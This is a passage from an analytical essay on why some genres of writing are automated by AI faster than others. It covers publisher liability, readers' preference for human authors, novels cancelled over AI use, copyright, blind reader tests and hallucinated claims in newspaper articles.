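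| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather, where an error costs $20 | None | $0.02 | $19.88 |
| Court | None | $50.00 | −$30.10 |
| Court | $10, and errors fall to 1 in 20,000 | $2.50 | $7.40 |
| Court, by a publisher with only $1,000 to lose | None | $1.00 | $18.90 |

A publisher that is liable for errors will still publish weather reports without having anyone read them first. For court reports, it will either hire a checker, as in Montreal, or drop the genre, as Salmeri did. Neither choice requires a person to write the story. Liability leads publishers to have people check text and to avoid risky subjects, which is a narrower claim than the view's original one.

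The reply does not hold for the last row, because a publisher with almost nothing to lose, or one that nobody can find, can ignore the cost. Liability therefore restrains established newspapers more than it restrains anonymous sites, and it may leave the riskiest stories to the publishers least able to pay for their mistakes.

American defamation law may protect a publisher who doesn't read what it publishes. A politician who sues has to show that the publisher knew a story was false or seriously doubted it, and a publisher who reads nothing has no doubts about any particular story. Courts might decide that it is reckless to publish unread text from a system known to invent facts, but the question is largely open. The English public-interest defence is harder for such a publisher to use, because it requires a reasonable belief that publishing the story was in the public interest, which is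 hard to hold about a story one hasn't read. Italian criminal law is stricter still. It punishes a newspaper's responsible editor for negligently failing to exercise the control needed to prevent defamation, so failing to read can itself be the offence. Whether that rule would apply to an outlet like Redazione Zero depends on how the outlet is registered.

Review can also become a formality, since an editor's name would satisfy a byline policy even if the editor had little time to check the draft. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explain how they are changing their workflows as human oversight comes under pressure. An editor who approves 100 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is enough to catch a garbled sentence but seldom enough to call a source.

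### Harm that nobody has to pay for

The newspaper audit supports this view on crime, where the share of articles flagged for AI use was well below average. Health coverage seems to be a serious problem for the view, because bad medical information can kill people, yet the flagged share there was more than twice as high.

A person whom a newspaper wrongly calls a murderer can sue for defamation, but a reader who follows bad advice usually has no claim against the publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating wild ones. A US appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. If publishers respond to the harm they might have to pay for, they will be more careful with crime reporting than with health advice. That would fit the ebook figures, in which health and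 self-help were among the categories with the most AI-generated text.

This defense makes the view less flattering to publishers, and it doesn't explain every case. Salmeri limited health coverage although a lawsuit over it was less likely, so conscience or reputation must matter to some owners. Hearst and Boone Newsmedia publish under much the same law, yet Boone's flagged share was more than fifteen times Hearst's. A large company has more money to lose, which might account for part of that gap. It is harder to explain why religion coverage had almost the same flagged share as crime coverage, since a mistake about a church supper is unlikely to do serious harm.

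## The view that readers want a human author

People read a prison memoir partly because its author served the sentence, and the same pages would interest them much less if a model had invented the prisoner. Some writers and publishers think the author matters in a similar way to readers of literary fiction, personal essays, advice columns, criticism and signed opinion. They see the author as part of what the reader buys in these genres, so a machine can't supply the whole product, however cheap or accurate its sentences are.

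### Human origin as a scarce good

The Authors Guild, the main American association of professional writers, took this position when it launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said the scheme was partly about "acknowledging the reader's desire for human connection".

In October 2026 the American political magazine Current Affairs banned AI-generated prose and illustrations, and its article *Why We’re Banning AI* commits it to "remaining handmade". Werdmuller (2026), in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*, quotes two reasons from Nathan Robinson's article. Robinson wants technology to help workers instead of replacing them, and he doesn't want readers to mistake "the product of disembodied mathematical formulas" for somebody's thoughts. Only the second reason is about readers. The magazine wrote the ban into its union contract,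 which still lets journalists use AI for other parts of their work. For example, a writer could use a model to search a court file but would have to write the essay about it themselves.

Some economists make the argument more generally. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago expects that as machines make most things cheaply, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a person's involvement. A publisher can generate another thousand essays for almost nothing, but a favourite essayist can work only so many hours a month. If readers still want that essayist's work, its value should rise relative to everything else.

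A preference for human authors protects them only if buyers can tell human text from generated text. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when buyers can't make such distinctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers would pay $15 for a novel they knew to be human and $3 for one they knew to be generated. If a quarter of all novels are generated and nobody can tell which, a sensible reader will pay $12. If the share rises to half, the price falls to $9. A novelist who needs $11 a copy to make a living then gives up, which raises the generated share again. Anyone selling a generated novel also earns more by not disclosing that it was generated.

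Readers seem to be bad at telling human writing from a model's. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which Minerva Suvanto and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of short excerpts. One excerpt in each pair came from a detective novel by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers, and the other was a model's rewrite of the same passage. People picked the human excerpt in 297 of 595 attempts, no better than chance. A program that looked only at which words each excerpt contained was right 98% of the time. But the rewrites kept Christie's and Sayers's plots and details, and each excerpt was only about 100 words long, so readers might do better with a whole generated novel.

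### Two cancelled novels

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and discontinued the British edition it had published the previous autumn. The New York Times thought *Shy Girl* was the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports that the Times had taken its evidence to Hachette, but that the publisher says it decided to cancel before the Times published its article.

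Ballard denies having used AI herself, and told the Times that an acquaintance who edited the original, self-published version had used it without her knowledge. If that is right, a detector could correctly flag the text as AI-generated while the public wrongly believed that Ballard had used AI.

Hachette said it was protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, told Publishers Weekly (*While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers*, 2026) that such limits tend to reflect a market position more than an ethical principle, and that Hachette became concerned after readers pushed back. Hachette uses AI to write short marketing text, which fits Noorda's reading, since readers don't choose a book based on who wrote its blurb. But readers had complained for months about the novel's prose and lack of depth, so some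 of them may have objected to bad writing, whether or not AI had produced it.

The second book, *C'était ça ou mourir* by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was selling well when its Quebec publisher, Boréal, dropped it. On October 21, 2026, Boréal announced that new evidence pointed to AI use in the writing, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the publisher that there was none. Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*.

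*Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026) reports that Boréal had found traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's files. Metadata records something about how a file was made, so it is stronger evidence than a detector's assessment of the prose. It may not show how much a model contributed, and Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Streit um Bestseller* (2026) notes that Boréal concedes the extent is unclear. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reports that Orélien maintains he wrote the book. La Télé had earlier reported that he denied using AI but admitted to plagiarism, which would give a publisher a separate reason to drop an author.

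The German publisher Rowohlt kept its planned translation for some time. On November 13 it cancelled the book, which it had scheduled for spring 2027 (Knipphals, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, 2026). Rowohlt's stated reason was that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software.

Briefly's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* reports that *Shy Girl* had sold only 1,800 copies in Britain, so Hachette gave up little there. Boréal, however, gave up a bestseller that readers had evidently found good enough to buy. Its decision is therefore better evidence that publishers care about a book's origin as well as its quality. Opinion varies even in the French-speaking book world. Qué!'s *Boréal rompe con Thélyson Orélien por usar IA* (2026) reports that a French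 prize for books written with AI began that same week.

### Warranties and proof

Book contracts have long included a warranty, or promise of fact, that the author's work is original, and Penguin Random House's still do, according to Publishers Weekly. As FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing* points out, "original" is vague. An AI-generated chapter may copy nobody and still not be what the publisher thought it was buying. Hachette therefore also requires authors to disclose any use of AI in the writing process, and some literary agencies prohibit it.

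If an author breaks such a promise, the publisher can usually cancel the book and demand its advance back. This should deter an author with a large contract far more than someone who uploads novels to Amazon under a pen name. But the promise doesn't help anyone find out whether the author kept it.

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, lost a book deal in July 2026 over questions about how his novel was written. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, had won a 14-way auction for the crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a second book, at a reported $2.4 million. After an editor raised questions, his agents withdrew the novel without saying that a machine had written it. They said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

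Falade strongly denies that AI wrote the manuscript. He says he used AI only for research, and he has cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages as proof. He also believes people doubted him partly because he is Black. Plagiarism Today estimates that the agents gave up at least $300,000 in commission, so they presumably had serious doubts, but nobody outside the agency knows why. The agents had never run an AI detector on the manuscript. Trade publications and a journalist did, and the journalist's report listed 46 em dashes.

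In November a British publisher ran the AI detector Pangram on *Wild Horse Country*, a debut novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, and her agent withdrew the book because of the result. Deals were falling through, reportedly including one for two books in Germany, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). The agent acknowledged in a letter that Mertens had provided eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. Kathleen Schmidt, who reposted the letter, asked why Pangram had flagged the book if two other detectors had not. Mertens denies using AI and says she can show she wrote the novel herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

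The reliability of a flag depends on the detector's false positive rate, which nobody has published for novels like these. Suppose publishers scan 10,000 manuscripts, of which 500 contain generated text, and the detector catches 450 of those. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly what the newspaper audit found on old opinion pieces, it also flags about 10 human authors, or 2% of everyone flagged. With the 1.8% rate that Graphite measured on web articles, it flags 171 human authors, more than a quarter of everyone flagged. A wrongful rejection may end an innocent debut author's career, while the publisher loses only one book among many. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, the literary scout Kelly Farber writes of "witch hunts" and calls for the industry to act collectively.

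Some magazines have shifted the burden of proof to the writer. The New Atlantis, an American journal on science and technology, bans AI-generated text and AI editing, including grammar fixes. If an essay reads like AI, the editors will presume that it is unless the writer proves otherwise. The journal also has a practical motive. Its unsolicited submissions rose from under 10 a month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). At half an hour each, reading them would now take about 40 hours a month instead of less than five. Extra Teeth (2026), a Scottish literary magazine that also refuses AI-written work, has only 16 places in each issue.

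Certificates let authors declare their work human before anyone accuses them of using AI. In March 2026 the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, launched a logo that authors and publishers can put on books whose text no AI generated (Waring 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). Both this logo and the Authors Guild's mark rely mainly on the author's word. In Akerlof's terms, such a mark helps buyers only if authors would lose more by lying than they gain from the mark. It may work for novelists with a reputation to protect, but it gives buyers little assurance about authors using a pen name they can easily abandon.

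### What a publisher buys

American copyright law gives publishers a reason to worry about generated text even if readers don't mind it. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that the law protects a model's output only where a person determined enough of its expression. Prompting alone is generally not enough. Someone who substantially rewrites a generated chapter can own the copyright in their changes, but not in the generated sentences they keep.

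Copyright can give a book written with AI little protection. Elisa Shupe wrote a novel with ChatGPT, and in 2024 the Copyright Office registered only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of its text. Others may not copy the whole book, but in theory they could rearrange its sentences and sell the result.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling that copyright requires a human author. The applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a novelist has to write to get copyright when a model writes the rest.

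A publisher that pays $2.4 million for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it. If part of the text has no copyright, rivals may be free to sell that part too, and a film studio may hesitate to pay for an adaptation. A copier would have to know which passages a model had written, since a wrong guess would infringe the author's rights. The missing copyright is more likely to be discovered when the publisher sues someone and the defendant's lawyers ask how the author wrote the book. Applicants for registration must tell the Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of generated text, so a publisher whose author has misled it may file an inaccurate claim.

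Copyright and readers' wishes predict that genres will be automated in much the same order, so it is hard to tell which explains that order. A weather report is worthless the next day, so its publisher hardly needs an exclusive right to it, but a novel may sell for decades. FutureParty reports that publishers require originality largely for copyright reasons, and Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, also raises the law as a possible motive for Hachette. It seems a weaker motive for Rowohlt, because German law gives a translator a separate copyright in the translation. Rowohlt could probably have kept exclusive rights to its German text, though perhaps not the exclusive right to translate the book.

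### The Wall Street Journal and ghostwriters

In August 2026, Wall Street Journal opinion editor Paul Gigot defended publishing an AI-assisted article by the financier Stanley Druckenmiller without disclosing the AI use, saying it reflected Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion", according to Harrison Dupré. Gigot called AI a "fact of modern life" that people will use for research, grammar and editing. Druckenmiller said, "It's my message," and compared using AI to using a calculator for mathematics.

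On this account, readers of a signed opinion piece want to know what the person who signed it thinks and don't care who chose the words. Ghostwriting suggests that this is often true. Politicians have put their names to speeches and articles written by their staff for generations. Prince Harry's memoir *Spare* sold more than 1.4 million copies on its first day in 2023, even though the press had already named the novelist J. R. Moehringer as its ghostwriter. Buyers evidently wanted to read about Harry's life and didn't need him to have written the book himself.

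A ghostwriter does things that a model may not, though. Moehringer had long conversations with Harry, and a good ghostwriter notices when a story doesn't make sense and asks about it. Someone who gives a model three bullet points may get back arguments they have never considered and then sign them. Gigot's defence covers an author whose opinion existed before the draft, but an editor can't easily tell which came first. Unlike a model, a human ghostwriter also owns a copyright and can transfer it.

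If Gigot is right, the original claim covers too many genres. In memoir and signed opinion, the author supplies the experiences or the position, and someone else can write the text. A critic must have seen the play, and an advice columnist must have the judgement that readers trust, but either could in principle dictate notes to a model. In literary fiction and the personal essay, the writing is harder to hand over because the wording is much of what the reader came for.

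### Hidden text and names on covers

Two predictions follow from this view. The first is that generated text will enter these genres secretly, because authors who admit to using it lose whatever readers would have paid for a human author. There are signs of this. Two publishers told the New York Times anonymously that they had found authors secretly using AI, according to FutureParty. Entangled Text reports that the romance writer Coral Hart publishes AI-written novels under 21 pen names and advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI.

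But undisclosed AI use is also common in other genres. The newspaper audit found that few flagged articles carried a disclosure, and most of the flagged articles were ordinary news, which people rarely read for its author. Publishers may expect any label to put readers off. Experiments with labelled text can test that expectation, but we can't conclude from missing labels that readers care more about who wrote an essay than who wrote a sports report.

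The second prediction is that generated text will spread where the author is only a name on a cover. Carolyn Keene, the credited author of the Nancy Drew mysteries since 1930, never existed. Hired writers produced the books from outlines, and children read them for the detective. A publisher could give such outlines to a model, and readers would not lose an author they knew.

The ebook figures fit this prediction fairly well. Travel guides and computer manuals, which few people choose for their authors, had some of the highest shares of generated text, and fiction had some of the lowest. Loyalty to authors could also explain why romance has such a low share even though the genre rewards frequent releases. Hart's pen names show the limit of that explanation, since readers can be loyal to a name without knowing who writes under it or whether the writer is human. Children's books fit the prediction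 badly, because they had one of the lowest shares even though many children couldn't name the author of a favourite story.

The difference between new and established writers also supports the view. Ebooks by new writers contained generated text much more often than those by returning writers, and new writers have no existing readers to disappoint. Guest opinion writers were flagged far more often than veteran columnists, whose readers come back for a familiar voice. Both patterns could also occur because experienced writers need less help.

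## The view that genres hold out only until models write well enough

On this view, the order in which genres are automated depends entirely on how well models write compared with the people who use them. A first-time author may gain a great deal from a model that writes better than they do, while an experienced novelist gains little from one that writes worse. People hand over a kind of writing once a model does it about as well as they can, so the plainest and most formulaic genres go first and the others follow as models improve. According to this view, people still write some genres themselves only because today's models do them badly.

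Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) wrote in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* that a model could not yet hold a novel's plot, theme and quality together over thousands of words, but that it was "merely a matter of time" before one could. They also pointed out that people write novels piecemeal and revise them many times, so a model that produces one good page is already useful to someone willing to guide it through the next 300.

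If this view is right, short texts will be automated before long ones. In *Problems with AI prose*, a critic of machine writing advises developers to concentrate on passages of under 200 words, which take little effort to generate and judge. The critic doesn't expect models to write well at length until they can write strong short pieces. Coral Hart's romance system also progressed from paragraphs to whole novels.

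Most of the evidence comes from blind comparisons, in which people judge human and generated texts without knowing which is which.

### Poems by ChatGPT 3.5

The best-known early test used poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery took five poems from each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They compared these with the first five poems ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in each poet's style, without picking the best. In 2024 they reported that 1,634 people, each judging ten poems, correctly told the human poems from the AI ones 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

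In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on a seven-point scale. All five generated poems scored higher for overall quality than all five human ones, by an average of about one point. Some participants were told, truthfully or not, who wrote the poems, but those told nothing also preferred the generated ones, according to Nature Asia.

Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Every line rhymed in 89% of the generated poems, compared with 40% of the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the generated poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the generated poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

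In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names, and they often preferred the weaker ones. Casual readers therefore liked easy verse long before language models existed, but their taste doesn't determine what poetry editors print.

### Trained writers against trained models

Some people blame the flatness of machine prose on how companies train their models. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read doubts that any inherent technical limit stops models from matching human prose. But he thinks there is little money in awkward, distinctive writing, because paying customers want smooth paragraphs for cover letters and book reports. If training causes the flatness, different training should remove it.

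Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this view. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the 50 authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on everything the author had published.

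The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They compared one human excerpt with one generated excerpt at a time and chose the better one. The table shows how often they chose the generated one.

| Judges | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
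| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the shares for fine-tuned models directly, and those for prompted models follow from their odds ratios. These ratios can make preferences seem stronger than they were. Trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style means they chose the machine's text about three times in four.

In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that general readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while trained writers looked at narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. General readers also agreed little about quality, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Trained writers scored 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. General readers thus had very mixed tastes and only a modest overall preference for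 the machine, and the trained writers' change of mind is the more striking result.

Fine-tuning also affects estimates of how much published writing is AI-generated. The detector Pangram recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Studies that rely on detectors will miss most text by authors who fine-tune a model, so they will undercount generated text if the practice spreads.

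Fine-tuning cost about $81 per author, compared with roughly $25,000 for a professional to write the same amount, according to the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). The $81 excludes the work of turning raw output into a coherent book. In the interview, Paramveer Dhillon said he was fairly confident that the style result would extend to longer works, because a voice becomes apparent quickly. A plot takes longer to become apparent, so his argument covers only part of what a novel needs.

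The task also favoured the models. They could learn from the author's complete works, while the human writers had to imitate someone else, which few novelists do for a living. A comparison with the 28 writers' own fiction might have had a different result. But the models are now more than a year old, and current ones might do better.

### Newer tests of fiction, news and essays

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six complete short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the generated stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The researchers told every reader who had written the story, but misinformed some of them so that they could separate the effect of the text from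 the effect of the label.

Weisberg thinks the generated stories were easier to process, partly because they usually stated their themes outright. With only three stories on each side, one dull human story could account for much of the gap.

Two smaller tests had similar results. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 readers slightly preferred two ChatGPT-4o stories to one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, and his readers preferred the AI-generated ones to those by award-winning authors (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*).

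The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports a study in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. The Villanova study used different stories, so its more favourable result for AI may not be due to better models.

The most widely discussed test was a New York Times quiz in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 picked passages of strong writing and wrote its own version of each, and readers chose the one they liked better. *Problems with AI prose* lists the results:

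| Genre | Human author | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy | 50% | 50% |
| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan | 35% | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop | 52% | 48% |

Claude's only clear win was on the science writing passage, which was the one nonfiction passage and the closest to an essay in these tests. The passages were just a few sentences long, and the newspaper's readers chose whether to take part.

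A close reading can reverse such a verdict. *Problems with AI prose* praises Le Guin's line "To light a candle is to cast a shadow" because it is physically true as well as symbolic. In Claude's version, a fever brought down "will rise again somewhere", with no explanation of why it should. But another reader defended Claude's answer to Mantel in a reply, so careful readers disagree too.

Other nonfiction tests used shorter texts. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and generated titles for 50 medical papers and preferred the generated one 61.8% of the time. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters tended to prefer scientific passages after a model had revised them, especially for clarity and excitement. Because the model was revising existing passages, this result doesn't show how well it writes its own.

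Researchers studying news have mostly tested whether readers can spot generated text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on articles by people and by six models. The participants could not reliably tell the two apart, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer. CJR's readers did a little better in an undated quiz of five opening sentences, with 59.87% correct. Neither test measured which text was more useful, and readers may find two reports dull even if they can't tell them apart.

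### What an excerpt leaves out

Read argues that models have an unfair advantage in these tests. Companies train chatbots by showing people two answers and rewarding the model for the one they prefer, so a quiz of paired passages resembles the models' training. He also suspects that people pick whichever passage they believe a human wrote, since they like a text less when it is labelled AI-generated. If so, their preferences will shift as they learn what machine prose looks like.

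Length is a more basic problem. A 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk objected to the Times quiz, arguing that literature depends on a voice and ideas developed over thousands of words. FlowingData (2026) also guessed that longer passages would favour human writers "for now".

Participants in these tests also did not return to a text a month later or read 50 texts by the same author. People who follow a weekly column do read many pieces by one author, and they may tire of a voice that seemed pleasant the first time.

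Judging stories one at a time also can't reveal how similar they are to one another. *StoryScope* (2026) compares 61,608 stories, with one person and five models each writing a story for every prompt. It scores each story on 304 features of its narrative rather than its wording. The five models' stories were similar to one another and clearly different from the human ones, even after editing for style. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile for how unusual their narrative choices were, and generated stories averaged the 49th. An editor who receives 200 generated stories will notice that they resemble one another, even though a reader who sees only one may enjoy it.

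### Rare phrases in best-selling novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, almost all of them genre fiction. They found that more than 25% of the text was AI-generated in a fifth of the novels.

For the highest-earning novels, the researchers also measured how much of the wording occurs in other books. They looked for every phrase of at least five words that meets two conditions. It must appear in between one and five other volumes in the Google Books index, and it must be missing from a huge snapshot of the web. The first condition removes phrases that many books share, and the second removes those that circulate online. The score is then

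coverage = words inside at least one rare phrase / all words in the book

Each word counts only once, even if several phrases contain it. If words 1 to 6 of a 12-word sentence match one rare phrase and words 4 to 9 match another, nine words are covered and the sentence scores 75%.

| Group of 200 books | Average coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Best-sellers with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Self-published best-sellers without AI text | 37.2% |
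| Fiction that won or was up for major prizes | 19.1% |

Phrases from the first group include "The question circled his mind like a vulture" and "my stomach flip-flopping ...".

A high score doesn't prove that a model copied from anyone. Two writers can independently produce the same five words, especially in genres that rely on stock phrases. The measure adds up matches from many different books, so it can't trace a passage to one of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the matching phrase may itself be machine-written, so one generated novel could match another. The human best-sellers scored only 4.4 points lower than the generated ones but differed from the prize-winners by 18 points. The score therefore varies more between popular and literary fiction than between human and generated writing.

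The score doesn't measure quality either. A book can score low because its phrases appear in no other book or because they are common across the web. A page of random words would score close to zero. All 400 books were best-sellers, and within the AI group, those that earned more tended to have higher coverage.

These figures suggest that writing "well enough" means different things in different genres. If romance readers enjoy familiar scenes in familiar language, a model can satisfy them long before it could satisfy a Booker Prize jury. Substantial AI text became more common in all eight fiction genres in the study between 2023 and early 2026, and it reached fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror last.

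### Long guidebooks and short news reports

This view explains the timing of automation better than most other explanations do. Source material, low-paid genres and defamation law all existed long before AI-generated ebooks, which spread rapidly only after models improved. But the price of text fell at the same time, and the two changes are hard to separate because a better draft needs fewer hours of paid editing.

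The order this view predicts fits the evidence less well. If short texts were automated first, news reports of a few hundred words should be far more automated than books. But in 2025 over 60% of new Amazon ebooks contained AI text, compared with under 1% of news articles in three national papers. Children's books are among the shortest books, yet they had one of the lowest shares of any ebook category, although the need for illustrations may have slowed automation there.

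Defenders of this view can reply that a text only has to be good enough for whoever decides to publish it. On Amazon that is the uploader, who may be satisfied with a guidebook that no editor would accept. With that change the prediction holds, but who controls publication then explains most of the pattern, and model quality only a little. Model quality also can't explain why Boone Newsmedia had a far higher share of articles flagged as AI-generated than Hearst, because both companies can buy the same models.

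### Kitchen tables and confidential sources

A model that wrote better than any living journalist would still have nothing to report if sources would not talk to it. Hannah Drown of the Plain Dealer had to persuade families in Lorain County to talk to her at their kitchen tables, and better prose would not have helped her do that. A nurse who could lose her job for revealing falsified records has a harder decision to make, and will probably look for a reporter who has protected sources before.

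Those who expect full automation answer that much of the news needs no such access. Outlets such as RuntimeWire and Moj Kraj already publish stories that their software assembles from existing sources. Chien and colleagues tested agents that search for material, edit it and rephrase it as an article. If a newspaper consists mostly of announcements, filings and other outlets' reports, such systems could produce most of it.

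Tests of these systems still provide little evidence about reporting. Chien and colleagues used GPT-4 as the main judge of the finished articles, after finding that it agreed with human judges 72% of the time. GPT-4 compared the articles on six qualities, including factual consistency, importance and readability. None of the six measures whether an article contains previously unpublished information.

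Even an AI agent that could interview people would have to win their trust. A nurse, for example, would want to know who at the newspaper, or at the company running the model, could read the record of what she said.

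## Whether checking cancels the saving

Responsibility for errors would hardly slow the automation of court reporting if an editor could make a generated report safe to publish in five minutes, because the publisher would pay for the five minutes and keep the rest of the saving. But if checking takes as long as writing the report, or misses too many errors, the saving disappears and people will keep writing court reports.

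Three terms of the break-even rule matter here: the cost of the check (V), the chance that a serious error survives it (p) and the loss such an error causes (L). Publishers rarely release figures for any of them, so estimates have to come from audits, surveys and corrections.

### Errors in published articles

For their newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles by hand, 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the flagged articles and 5 of the others, a ratio of 8.2. With samples this small, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 20.

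A hallucinated claim here is a fluent statement that is false or doesn't match its source. An article with one wrong date counts the same as one full of invented quotations. One flagged article said 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, when the share is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", so the article may have repeated a speaker's mistake. In a report of a local board meeting, most of the quotations don't appear in the transcript, although many resemble what people said. An article about one newspaper's own history said it printed five days a week instead of two, an error anyone on the staff could have corrected.

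The gap between 41 and 5 may partly reflect which newspapers publish flagged articles. A few chains and a minority of small papers publish a large share of them, and those papers may have too few editors to catch mistakes in any article. If 15% of the human-written articles at such papers also contained a false claim, the flagged articles would be wrong less than three times as often as the human-written ones. Comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same newspaper would remove this problem. If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may also have checked those more closely.

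An editor who checks a draft thoroughly usually rewrites some of it, and enough rewriting can change Pangram's label from AI-generated to mixed or human-written. The 100 flagged articles therefore probably include few that anyone checked carefully. The 41% is a fair guide to what happens when a newspaper publishes a model's draft nearly unchanged, but not to what would remain after a good check.

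### How each kind of error shows itself

The same errors recur in this sample and in Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of failures that appears in the British trade publication Press Gazette.

| Error | Published example | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented quotation | Words that Canada's opposition leader never said | A recording, a transcript or the person quoted |
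| Wrong figure | 52% of women on Medicaid | The original statistic |
| Wrong date | A government programme ending in 2030 instead of 2027 | The law or an official notice |
| Nonexistent book | Titles in a summer reading list | A library catalogue |
| Nonexistent expert | A supposed art therapist whom outlets quoted more than 30 times | A search for the expert's practice, or a meeting |

Quotations cause the most trouble. The model at the Plain Dealer's rewrite desk in Cleveland gets them wrong more often than anything else, according to CJR. A model that summarises a speech may put its own summary in quotation marks, and the result sounds like the speaker. In the Canadian case, the New York Times took more than two weeks to correct the quotation. Peter Vandermeersch, the European journalist in Emily Bell's column, had AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 blog posts,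 CJR reports. He had relied on AI summaries of reports without going back to the originals.

A program can catch many invented quotations with little effort by searching the source for the exact words. The search fails if the source is missing, and it can't show whether AI wrote a quotation that matches its source. Russell and colleagues tested longer quotations separately. About 24% of the flagged articles with such quotations had at least one that looked generated, compared with 3% of the articles labelled human-written. Some of these quotations may be real statements that a press office wrote with AI.

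Other errors can't be caught by searching for a name or figure. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a reporting task with 300 documents about the legal disputes over TikTok. Overall, 30% of the outputs contained at least one hallucination, with rates of about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Few of these hallucinations involved invented names or numbers. More often, a model described a source in terms the document didn't support or presented one party's opinion as fact. The models tested are more than a year old, but this kind of error matters in court reporting, where "prosecutors say he took the money" can become "he took the money" without any name or figure being wrong.

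### What four failures cost

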